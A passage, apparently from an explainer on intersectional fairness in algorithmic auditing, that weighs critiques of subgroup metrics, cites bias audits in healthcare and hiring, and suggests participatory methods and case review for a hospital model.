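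### What subgroup metrics leave out

Better data would not satisfy critics who think comparing subgroups is too narrow a reading of intersectionality. Youjin Kong, as summarized by Vethman and colleagues, argues in *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (2022) that focusing on race and gender as attributes distracts from racism and sexism, makes the choice of subgroups arbitrary, and neglects aspects of fairness unrelated to how benefits and harms are distributed.

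The objection about arbitrary subgroups is also statistical, since the choice of groups partly determines whether an auditor can detect anything. Knowing how discrimination works in a particular hospital would help an auditor pick a few groups in advance, instead of testing thousands and reaching no firm conclusion about any of them.

Measurement can still expose harm that people would otherwise overlook or deny. Vethman and colleagues accept this, citing Buolamwini and Gebru's audit of gender classifiers. The Fairlearn tutorial gives another example, a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that chose patients for extra care. The algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were because it used health spending as a stand-in for illness. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency in Barcelona, reports an impact ratio of 0.76 in shortlists for full-time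 jobs, even though women made up similar shares of registered job seekers (51.5%) and people hired (49.8%).

Buolamwini and Gebru's audit pointed to a problem, but Vethman and colleagues report that the two warned against using such measurements to certify a system as free of bias. The warning matters even more for groups with few cases, because a handful of cases can reveal a serious failure but can't show that the system works well for that group.

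Vethman and colleagues recommend adding interviews and focus groups with the people affected, and involving them before anyone decides what the system is for. They also suggest giving people ways to complain collectively and anonymously, since they may be too ashamed or too exposed to complain alone. These recommendations come from 63 papers and a workshop with 27 participants. The study did not test whether following them makes systems fairer, but they address questions that can't be settled by measuring error rates, including whether the hospital should use a model at all.

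The hospital can also review individual cases. Doctors could read the records of the five women and look for what led the model to flag them. If all five had arrived by ambulance, for example, the hospital would have reason to worry that the model misses women who need care but come in on their own. Doctors could also review the cases of some of the 975 Black women whom the model did not flag, starting with those whose symptoms are poorly recorded, and ask them whether they got the care they needed. This review can't estimate an FNR, because the doctors would choose cases for what they might reveal. But finding even one woman whose need went unrecorded would show that the hospital's count of five is too low.
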